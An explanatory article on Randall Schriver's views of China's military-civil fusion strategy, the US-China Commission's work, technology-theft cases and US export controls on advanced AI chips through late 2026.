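# Randall Schriver on China's military-civil fusion and US technology protection

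## Schriver's career and the meaning of military-civil fusion

Randall Schriver (born 1967) is an American specialist on China and Taiwan. He was the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific in 2018 and 2019, and he chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for its 2026 report. He argues that China uses its civilian industry and foreign technology to build up its armed forces, and that the United States must therefore protect its own technology. The first half of that argument concerns military-civil fusion, a Chinese state strategy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each strengthens the other. American officials, including Schriver, have defined the strategy in different ways, so the meaning of a claim about it depends on which definition the speaker is using.

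### Career

According to his official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hon. Randall Schriver, Chair, 2026 Report Cycle*, Schriver worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1998. For part of that time he was the senior official responsible for relations with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and for military ties with Taiwan. From 2001 he worked at the State Department, first as chief of staff to Deputy Secretary Richard Armitage and then, until 2005, as a deputy assistant secretary whose area included China and Taiwan.

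In 2008 Schriver and Mark Stokes, a retired Air Force officer, founded the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank in Arlington, Virginia. It became the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security in April 2025, and Schriver chairs its board. The institute strongly supports Taiwan and takes grants and contracts from the US government, friendly governments and large corporations, which is relevant context for his statements as chairman.

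He returned to the Pentagon in January 2018 as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs and left at the end of 2019. He led a team of nearly one hundred people and was the secretary's principal adviser on the region. He also presented the annual report on Chinese military power that the Pentagon must by law send to Congress. The Department of Defense (2019) called that report the US government's authoritative assessment when it announced his press briefing of 3 May 2019. Schriver later joined the Commission, where he was vice chair for the 2025 report and became chair for the next one. He holds a seat until the end of 2027.

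### How the Commission works

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor, investigate and report annually on what trade with China means for US national security. The leaders of the two parties in Congress choose its members. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, reappointed Schriver. The Democrat Chuck Schumer appointed Michael Kuiken, the vice chair for 2026, according to *The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission at 25* (2026), the Clements Center's notice of an event where Schriver and Kuiken spoke.

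The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does much of its work in public hearings, for which witnesses submit written testimony. At an April 2023 hearing on China's pursuit of defence technologies, Kania (2023) testified in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to catch up with the United States and then overtake it. The Commission posts transcripts and statements online. It also takes briefings, some of them classified, from US agencies, the military, the intelligence community and foreign officials. Findings from the classified briefings can go into a classified annex, according to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Members also travel. In July 2026, Schriver and Kuiken led a bipartisan visit to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, recorded in the Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns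 from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

All of this feeds into the annual report, which normally reaches Congress in November. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* page dates the latest report to 18 November 2026. That report covers, among other topics, the AI stack, the layers that AI depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Each report includes recommendations. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, counts 28 in 2025 and describes the Commission's stance as generally hardline. Congress may act on the recommendations or ignore them, and the Commission itself cannot write a rule, block a sale or fine a company.

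This procedure affects what anyone can fairly attribute to Schriver. His signed statements and spoken answers are evidence of his own views, while a unanimous report is evidence of what he was willing to endorse together with colleagues appointed by the other party. The 2025 report lists him as vice chair among the approving commissioners, and The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that they adopted it unanimously. The vote does not show which of the 28 proposals he would have written himself, or which he accepted to get the others.

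Schriver's Pentagon briefings need careful reading too, because he gave them as an official, stating his department's positions as well as his own. In *Briefing and Q&A on Military and Security Developments in China* (Schriver, 2019), a reporter asked for his response to Joe Biden's remark that China was no competitor. He replied that he would stick with the language of the National Security Strategy.

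### What fusion is and where it came from

The "fusion" in the name covers traffic in both directions. In the PLA's vocabulary, as Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, explains it, "spin-on" is the movement of civilian technology into the military and "spin-off" is the movement of military technology into civilian use. The strategy also reaches well beyond technology. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, takes six lines of effort from the Pentagon's 2024 report on China:

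- joining the defence industrial base to the civilian one
- integrating military and civilian science and technology
- combining military and civilian expertise
- building military requirements into civilian infrastructure
- using civilian logistics for military purposes
- widening national mobilisation for use in both competition and war

A railway bridge that engineers make strong enough for tanks would fall under this definition just as an AI model for target recognition would.

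The idea of military-civil fusion predates Xi Jinping. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon*, a US Air Force reference guide, notes that each generation of Party leaders promoted a version of it and left behind a set of overlapping terms. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2021, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai list the belief that Xi originated it among Washington's misconceptions.

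Xi raised the policy to a national strategy. Ryan Martinson traces the change in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article for The Diplomat that the aggregator QOSHE reposted. In March 2015 Xi called on China to "deeply implement" a fusion development strategy, and that year's defence white paper gave the subject its own subsection. The 13th Five-Year Plan in 2016 singled out the maritime, space and cyber domains for major projects. In 2017 the Party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development with Xi at its head, and every province then got its own commission, with an office to do the daily work. Lee puts the central body's membership at 26 senior leaders, drawn from the Party's top committee, the government and the military command. So many senior people were included in order to resolve disputes between ministries, state firms and the PLA that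 no single ministry could settle.

### How it works in practice

Procurement comes first, because a private firm cannot enter the system unless it can bid for military contracts. State-owned enterprises are the traditional base of Chinese arms production, and other firms must obtain qualifications before they can supply the PLA. Reforms to simplify that certification and tell civilian firms what the military needs have been slow. Tang cites the PLA's own newspaper to show that officials were still adjusting the certification procedures in 2025, eight years after Xi's commission was created.

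Shared standards let a factory sell the same component to civilian and military customers, so it does not need a second production line for a military order that may never be repeated. Infrastructure and transport can be shared in the same way. According to Lee, PLA logistics forces have signed cooperation agreements with companies such as JD Logistics, the delivery arm of an online retailer, and use them to build hubs that serve both military and civilian users.

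Joint laboratories bring civilian and military researchers together. In 2016 a national marine science laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy founded a joint laboratory for maritime fusion, led by a rear admiral. Martinson writes that its members have fitted underwater gliders, which oceanographers use for research, with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. Lee reports that several hundred universities are in fusion programmes, many with their own defence laboratories. To take part, universities must reorganise to meet state secrecy rules and accept repeated inspections.

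The remaining policy instrument is funding. The PLA funds university research, and a state-run investment fund buys into companies whose products have both military and civilian uses. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure that fund's name. Analysts disagree about whether such incentives are large enough to attract the best private firms.

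### The strategy without its name

Martinson found no reference to military-civil fusion in the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which China published on 13 March 2026. China had already dropped the term from the 14th plan in 2021, and he dates Xi's last public use of it to 2019.

The policy, however, appears in chapter 56 of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, an EU-backed legal project. The chapter lists instruments much like those just described. The government undertakes to coordinate military and civilian planning, make military and civilian standards interoperable, and improve equipment procurement. It also promises a better channel for the military to adopt frontier science from the civilian side, and says that all major infrastructure must meet defence requirements.

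Tang compared the outline with the previous two and treats the chapter as the fusion section under another title, with some new content. The reporting of military requirements appears for the first time under Xi, as do "green channels", which are fast routes for civilian technology into military programmes. Tang reads these channels as a sign of trouble as much as ambition, since a government would have little need for special routes if the ordinary ones worked.

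Martinson argues that Beijing responded to foreign criticism by concealing military-civil fusion. He has good evidence that the policy and its institutions survived: the Party Charter still lists fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, Shandong's provincial commission was operating in 2025, and the Qingdao laboratory took a blander name. He also infers that an unpublished national fusion plan almost certainly exists, because Guangdong province announced its own plan in an appendix. He may be right, but the appendix is limited evidence for such a confident conclusion. Chapter 56 also complicates his account of concealment, since Beijing has published the main commitments while hiding the label and no doubt many details.

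Schriver had made a similar observation about two other programmes in 2019. He told reporters that Chinese leaders had softened their rhetoric on the Made in China 2025 industrial plan and the Belt and Road infrastructure initiative after both caused concern abroad, but that the fundamental goals had not changed.

### Neighbouring ideas and rival definitions

The United States also wants commercial technology in its armed forces, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* presents China as partly following the American example. But the United States has no counterpart to Xi's commission, which oversees companies, universities and local governments and is charged with aligning them all with military needs. In 2019 a reporter asked Schriver whether firms had to choose between Pentagon work and the Chinese market. He answered that the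 department wanted companies to understand the vulnerabilities and possible trade-offs and then make their own decisions, though he allowed that harder choices might come.

Ordinary dual-use trade also differs from military-civil fusion. A Chinese phone maker that imports advanced chips is buying goods that could also be used in a weapon, but if the chips stay in phones, nothing has reached the PLA. Fusion matters to the exporter because it gives the state an organised path from the civilian buyer to the military user, and the exporter may be unable to see that path. Espionage needs no civilian partner, since an intelligence service can steal a design and hand it directly to a state arms manufacturer.

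In his 2019 briefing, Schriver discussed military-civil fusion separately from the acquisition of foreign technology. He used an older name, the "Civil-Military Integration Initiative", and said that under it China's leaders were "incentivizing the civilian sector of the economy to enter the defense market" to promote efficiency, innovation and growth. He then described cyber theft, targeted investment and the use of Chinese nationals' access to foreign military technology as further means of supporting military modernisation.

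Other officials soon described fusion more broadly. In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China, including foreign ones, must share their technologies with the military, and in January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said they must do so under penalty of law. The State Department's 2020 paper *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* begins its definition with the removal of barriers between civilian and military sectors, which Schriver had also described. It then adds "acquiring and diverting the world's cutting-edge technologies", including through theft. It lists methods such as investment, talent recruitment, academic collaboration, forced technology transfer and intelligence gathering, and so counts as part of fusion activities that Schriver had treated as separate.

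On compulsion, Schriver's narrower wording fits the Chinese documents better than the State Department's version does. If the law already delivered every company's technology to the PLA, the government would have little reason to promise in 2026 to improve the channels. A state can hold a power to compel and seldom use it, but ordering a firm to hand over an existing product does not get it to design the next one for the army. The incentives are meant to do that. The State Department's version has the merit of describing the problem as an American laboratory or exporter meets it, where the lawful partner and the covert collector may serve the same customer.

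In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers with ties to entities that took part in China's military-civil fusion strategy, so a person's visa could depend on how broadly officials defined the term. CNAS cites the attempted ban on TikTok as a case of defining it too broadly, because the administration called the video app an active participant in fusion but could produce little evidence that it harmed national security.

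The definitions also require different evidence. If a private Chinese company designs a drone at home and sells it to the PLA, that is fusion in exactly Schriver's 2019 sense, even though no foreign technology was transferred. If hackers steal a submarine design for a state shipyard, the State Department's definition covers the theft, but Schriver put cyber theft in a separate category. A long list of thefts would therefore show a good deal about Chinese espionage but almost nothing about whether private firms have entered the Chinese defence market.

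## The argument that civilian technology strengthens China's military

Schriver's case for protecting American technology depends on two things: Chinese companies entering the defence market, and China acquiring technology abroad. In his Pentagon briefing of 3 May 2019 he made most of the points separately and did not join them into an argument. Joined up, they run like this:

1. China's leaders want a world-class military by 2049 and want to be the leading power in the Indo-Pacific.
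2. They draw civilian companies into defence work to help get there.
3. They also obtain foreign technology through cyber theft, targeted investment and the access that Chinese nationals have to it.
4. So commercial and academic dealings with China can help the PLA even when no partner in them is military.
5. So the United States should protect its technology.

The third step, if true, is enough reason to guard American networks against hackers. Extending the argument to lawful sales, joint ventures and shared laboratories also requires the second and fourth steps. Critics have focused on this extension, which is also the part of the argument Schriver said least about.

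### Schriver's own words

Schriver told reporters that China's stated goal was a world-class military by 2049, and that its strategy was to "supplant the United States and become the preeminent power in the Indo-Pacific". The 2049 date is Beijing's own, but the aim of supplanting the United States is the Pentagon's interpretation. Five months later, at a think-tank event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2019), he said his department took China "at their word" about 2049.

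Few people dispute the part of the argument about military spending. He said China had backed its goal with almost two decades of near-double-digit growth in the official defence budget, and that real spending was perhaps higher still. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy put China's annual spending on military equipment above America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

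When a reporter asked where the PLA had gained most, Schriver named ballistic and cruise missiles. State-owned arms groups build China's missiles, so his clearest example of Chinese progress is not an example of private technology firms contributing. He added that China had "invested a lot in cyber, space, hypersonics, A.I.", his only mention of AI in the briefing, but did not say where the AI came from. He also called the PLA's strengths "niche areas of excellence" and said its training was less complex than America's.

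Schriver mentioned civilian companies in only one sentence, about incentives to enter the defence market, and did not say how many had entered. He was more specific about foreign technology, saying that China's efforts to acquire it in 2018 had targeted aviation and anti-submarine warfare. At Brookings, he described state-sponsored theft of both civilian and military technology.

The fourth step is mostly inferred rather than taken directly from Schriver's statements. He came closest to stating it when he said that the Made in China 2025 industrial plan put pressure on high-tech exporting nations in order to support China's development, "including, indirectly, its military development". "Indirectly" could cover civilian gains that help the military even when it is not a party to the deal. But he was talking about the industrial plan as a whole, not any particular sale or partnership.

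He said even less about universities. Academia comes up once in the May briefing, in a list of targets of Chinese influence operations, and his Brookings remarks do not mention university research. Support for the academic half of the fourth step therefore has to come from his remark about Chinese nationals' access to technology, or from other officials.

There is better support for the conclusion. At Brookings, Schriver spoke of "ongoing deep conversations with our allies about protection of the innovation base" and of the risks of new technologies such as 5G mobile networks.

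### How the technology leaves

The American prosecution of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is an example of the kind of effort Schriver described. In 2017 Xu arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, then pressed the engineer for details of the company's composite fan blades. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and an American jury convicted him in 2021.

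The anti-submarine case involved Qin Shuren, a marine equipment dealer living in Massachusetts. He shipped hydrophones (underwater microphones) to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does a great deal of research for the PLA. He concealed who the buyer was, and pleaded guilty in 2021.

Both cases support the fourth step because the visible Chinese partner in each was a university, but the hydrophone case supports it more strongly. The hydrophones had an obvious naval use and went to an institution with military customers. The fan blades were for airliner engines, so a benefit to the PLA is plausible but depends on a further step that prosecutors did not have to prove to win the conviction.

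The Pentagon's written report for 2019 also listed memory chips, but the best-known prosecution involving them was less successful. Federal prosecutors charged UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese one, with stealing designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. Much of the public record on technology theft consists of indictments, which do not always lead to convictions.

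The overall volume of espionage is still large. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. This is good evidence for the third step but weaker evidence of military benefit, since a stolen commercial design may end up in a competing commercial product.

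China has also gained a good deal without breaking any law. In aviation, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) holds Western governments partly responsible. The same committee's November 2026 investigation of AI alleged that China was using legal purchases, smuggling and fraud to try to control the whole AI supply chain and strengthen its military, according to an ANI wire story, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese AI models' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The second finding matters more for the fourth step, because selling training data is an ordinary business.

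Schriver accused the Chinese state of exploiting Chinese nationals' access, which is different from saying that they are all its agents. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou as part of a Party effort to find ethnic Chinese semiconductor experts around the world and win them for China. Taiwan is a major target. The documents are evidence of recruiting that extends well beyond Chinese citizens, but a name in a database does not show that the person handed anything over. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 described decades of damaging theft, while others warned against broad anti-China measures.

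### Data as a military resource

The Commission applied similar reasoning to data in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, in a chapter titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize: How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition". The title lists buying alongside stealing, so the Commission counts a lawful transaction as a possible route to the military, as in the fourth step of the argument. The whole Commission and its staff produced the chapter, not Schriver alone.

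*The People's Republic of Data*, a staff brief of August 2026, explains the reasoning behind this argument most clearly. China designated data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour and capital. The staff found that Beijing is using data to raise productivity and advance its AI goals, and also to improve its intelligence collection and military capabilities. They treated the commercial gains as only one part of a larger US-Chinese rivalry, because data also adds to a country's power.

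Unlike a fan blade, one copy of a dataset can serve many users at once. A company can use location records to place advertisements while an intelligence service uses the same records, without the seller's knowledge, to identify people who work at a naval base.

The Commission had taken evidence on the subject at a hearing on 30 April 2026, *Taking a Bigger Byte*. In testimony that month, Lin (2026) argued that acquiring data, keeping access to a network and disrupting it in a crisis are now parts of one continuous operation. On that view, a theft of records matters partly because the intruder could later use the same access to disrupt the network. Lin cited a 2025 US intelligence assessment that Beijing might consider aggressive cyber operations against military assets and critical infrastructure if it thought a major conflict was imminent.

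Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported that the Commission, worried about lawful sales, proposed barring data brokers from sending sensitive personal data to recipients under Chinese jurisdiction, even with the consumer's consent.

A stated plan to use data for military purposes does not show that a working military system exists. The University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) treats AI as central to China's hopes for military power, but also raises the question of how seriously analysts should take such sweeping plans. The staff brief is strongest on Beijing's aims, so it supports the first step of the argument better than the fourth.

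### The objection from Kania and Laskai

Kania and Laskai made the best-known criticism of this argument in their 2021 CNAS paper. They objected that American officials described China's ambition as if it were already normal practice in Chinese business, but they did not claim that military-civil fusion was harmless.

They argued that few Chinese technology companies work with the PLA. Defence work is slow and secretive, the state-owned arms groups do not want to share it, and a successful consumer technology firm can usually make more money elsewhere. If that is right, an American company that picked a Chinese technology partner at random would probably not pick a military supplier.

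They also doubted that the state could make up the difference by compelling companies. Party officials can put heavy pressure on one company over one project, but pressuring thousands would require officials who know what each firm has and what the PLA could do with it. It would also damage the private sector that Beijing relies on for growth. Knowing that the state has the legal power to compel companies therefore does little to help an exporter predict what will happen to a given shipment.

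Their remaining point was that US officials use "fusion" as a name for technology transfer in general. This seriously weakens the argument, because if a stolen engine design counts as fusion, the same theft supports both the second step and the third, and the case looks stronger than it is. Schriver distinguished fusion from technology transfer in 2019, so the criticism applies less to him than to Pence or Pompeo.

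The usual reply is that Kania and Laskai measured the wrong thing, because military planners care much more about what the PLA can do now than about whether Beijing met its own targets for fusion. If China wanted a thousand new suppliers and got two hundred, it would have missed its target, but the PLA could still use those two hundred, and in some fields one good supplier may be enough.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, attributes Beijing's growing shows of force partly to an advanced science and technology sector, and urges Washington to target the fusion programme. Its evidence includes the drones and other weapons in the September 2025 parade in Beijing. The parade is evidence of capability, but not of who designed the components. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judged that China was likely improving its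 ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes. That bears more directly on the dispute, although a ferry or a warehouse is easier to mobilise than a software team.

### What the PLA buys

Procurement records are a better test because they show who was paid. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded since 2010 rather than old state arms manufacturers. American export control and sanctions lists named only about 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers.

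Cole McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, did a similar study on a larger scale in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and found 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of those were "nontraditional vendors", firms that reported no state ownership. But state-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were still among the biggest individual winners.

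This finding is compatible with Kania and Laskai's because the two describe different populations. The few hundred repeat suppliers are a small share of China's thousands of AI companies but a large share of the PLA's AI suppliers. It can therefore be true both that most Chinese AI companies do not work for the military and that the military gets much of its AI from private companies. The second step of Schriver's argument requires only that private companies supply much of the military's AI, but an exporter judging one customer also needs to know that most AI companies do not work for the military.

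Public notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems, and a contract for translation software counts the same as one for targeting. Still, the records establish that private AI firms regularly sell to the PLA.

Officials have shifted their attention from categories of company to particular developers. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report has an annex on the AI developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of supporting military modernisation, which the company denied. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report described continued Chinese investment in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence and surveillance.

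A military can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without the developer's cooperation. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta had no dealings with the researchers. This is one of the clearest examples of the fourth step, because a military institute used something an American company had published for civilian reasons. The gain was probably small, since the model was already dated.

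### Google's laboratory in Beijing

Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017. The following June, after protests by its employees, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Many people in Washington compared the two decisions. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, and added that "indirect" might be too mild a word. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military. That July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and President Trump had looked into the matter and found no cause for concern.

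Schriver gave his May briefing during this dispute. He answered the question about American firms in China in general terms and did not name Google.

If Dunford was right, the benefit would have to reach the PLA by some route, and published research is the least convincing one. The centre did basic research and Google's scientists publish a great deal, but an officer in Beijing can read a paper from California as easily as one from the centre, so closing it would not have cut off the PLA's access to Google's published research.

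The movement of people is a more serious possibility. An engineer who learns to build large AI systems at Google can leave for a Chinese company, and that company may sell to the PLA. None of this requires anyone to break the law or serve in the military. By Kania and Laskai's account, most such moves would lead to civilian work, but the CSET records suggest that some would not. Academic contacts are another route, because Google also had ties to Tsinghua University, which does defence research.

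So the case gives some support to the fourth step, but only to the modest claim that such dealings *can* help the PLA. It doesn't support the second step, because Google was not a Chinese company entering the defence market, and nobody showed that the laboratory was used for theft. It also makes the conclusion harder to draw, because the Beijing laboratory let Google hire Chinese researchers who might otherwise have worked for a Chinese competitor, and a policy that closed it would have given up that advantage.

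The documented loss of AI technology from Google to China happened in California, where Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. His case belongs under Schriver's third step, and shutting the Beijing laboratory would not have prevented it.

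## Export controls, investment screening and research security

When asked in 2019 about firms that wanted both Pentagon contracts and Chinese customers, Schriver called for awareness of the trade-offs but not for a ban. He said the vulnerabilities would depend on the sector and that companies might at some point face "discrete decision points", which he did not describe.

This approach works only if a company can see the risk and has a reason to act on it. An exporter often cannot tell where its product will end up, and a firm with no Pentagon business loses nothing by ignoring the warning. Binding rules are meant for those cases. Congress strengthened the rules in August 2018, seven months after Schriver took office, with two laws passed as part of the annual defence bill. The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for licensing dual-use exports,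 and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act widened the government's power to review foreign investment in American companies. Schriver was responsible for regional policy, not licensing, so these laws are not evidence of his views.

### Export controls

An American company may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship an item to China, depending on the item, the buyer or the use. A chip above a set performance level needs a licence whoever the customer is, while even ordinary goods may need one if the buyer is on the department's Entity List. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review applications. Some rules apply abroad, so a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools may need American permission to ship a chip to China.

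Export controls mainly address lawful sales. They also let prosecutors charge smugglers, but they do not stop hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* discusses possible gaps in the chip rules, including computing power rented from third parties, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff.

The Commission's main proposal in 2025 was a single agency for what it called economic statecraft. According to the U.S.-China Commission's *Recommendations* page, the new body would combine at least four offices:

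- BIS, from the Commerce Department
- the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs financial sanctions, from the Treasury
- the Office of Export Control Cooperation, from the State Department
- the Defense Technology Security Administration, from the Pentagon

The Commission argued that China and Russia were evading American controls and that dividing the work among departments left nobody clearly accountable. It proposed an agency with law enforcement powers and access to intelligence on smuggling networks. The agency would report to one cabinet official or to the president, "unencumbered by the interagency processes".

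Those processes slow decisions down, but they also let one department object when another makes a mistake. A 2026 dispute supports arguments both for and against a single agency. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce also delayed blacklisting the company for months, until November. With a single agency in charge, responsibility for the delay would have been clear, but the Treasury would have had less standing to object if that agency's head had caused it.

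The U.S.-China Commission expected a merger to take years, so it also proposed changes to BIS itself. It wanted tracking technology in controlled chips, rewards for whistleblowers and an intelligence unit inside the bureau. It proposed replacing the "presumption of denial", which lets officials approve exceptions, with a "policy of denial". It also proposed that China rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud rather than buy them. The supplier would have to identify its customers and report suspected military use, and it could cut off a customer's access, which a seller cannot do after a chip reaches China.

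Schriver endorsed these proposals as a member of the Commission, whose 2025 report was unanimous according to *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (Price, 2025). In his own *Opening Statement* that day (Schriver, 2025), he discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea, space and China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, but did not mention export controls, investment screening or universities. He praised the recommendations "taken together" as a bipartisan endorsement of American leadership. One of them, on advanced technology competition, is in a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything he endorsed.

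### The 2026 supply certificate

In 2026, with Schriver as chair, the Commission proposed that Congress amend the 2018 export control law to require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to prove that their sales did not crowd out American supply, Radio Free Asia reported. The test would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

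This is a test of domestic supply, not of military use, so a sale to a company that supplies the PLA could pass during a glut, and a sale to a Chinese hospital could fail during a shortage. Other rules would have to address Schriver's main concern, that technology reaches the Chinese military through civilian buyers. The case for the certificate is that computing power is a strategic resource, so every scarce component that goes to China slows American AI development. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's H200 chip uses a type of high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's best chips also need, at a time when manufacturers had no spare capacity.

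BIS already had a similar requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that under a January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that American supply is sufficient, that no American customer will face a delay and that the order will not divert foundry capacity. The total computing performance it ships to China and Macau must also be less than half of what it ships to American customers. The Commission's proposal would name memory and packaging and put the requirement in a statute, so a later administration could not drop it by changing a regulation.

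### Where chip sales stood in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the controls overall by moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China. The Commission had asked for the opposite two months earlier.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, though that listing does not itself prohibit chip sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that Nvidia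 had approval to send 75,000 chips to each, and that the May 2026 records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The approval figures therefore do not measure how many chips China received.

Some H200s later reached China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales there in its third quarter, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping the chips and left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

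BIS then tightened the rules on renting computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. The Commission had also wanted supervised renting, but to replace sales, whereas BIS still allows H200 sales case by case.

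Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that lawmakers have agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December. The politics are unsettled, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned after President Trump intervened. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes his return as adding to calls from both parties for tighter limits.

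### Do controls buy time or speed up self-reliance?

The main objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Huang has made this argument, and adds that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Supporters of the controls reply that China is trying to replace American chips anyway, so controls at least slow it down in the meantime.

China's chip industry is still well behind that of the United States. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese maker, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *US report* that the Commission found the Chinese military was trying to obtain Nvidia's most advanced chips and that export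 controls were keeping it behind. The military would have less reason to seek American chips if Chinese ones were good enough.

Whether controls have made Chinese firms try harder remains unsettled, but Beijing's own behaviour is better evidence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that when Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing rationed them. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, while domestic chips took over the market. In turning away chips it was free to buy, Beijing was pursuing self-reliance for its own reasons. Critics can answer that years of controls led Beijing to distrust American supply, which is probably part of the explanation, but the Made in China 2025 plan aimed to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips years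 before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022.

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chip production:

| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to American computing | 5 times | 3 times |
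| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

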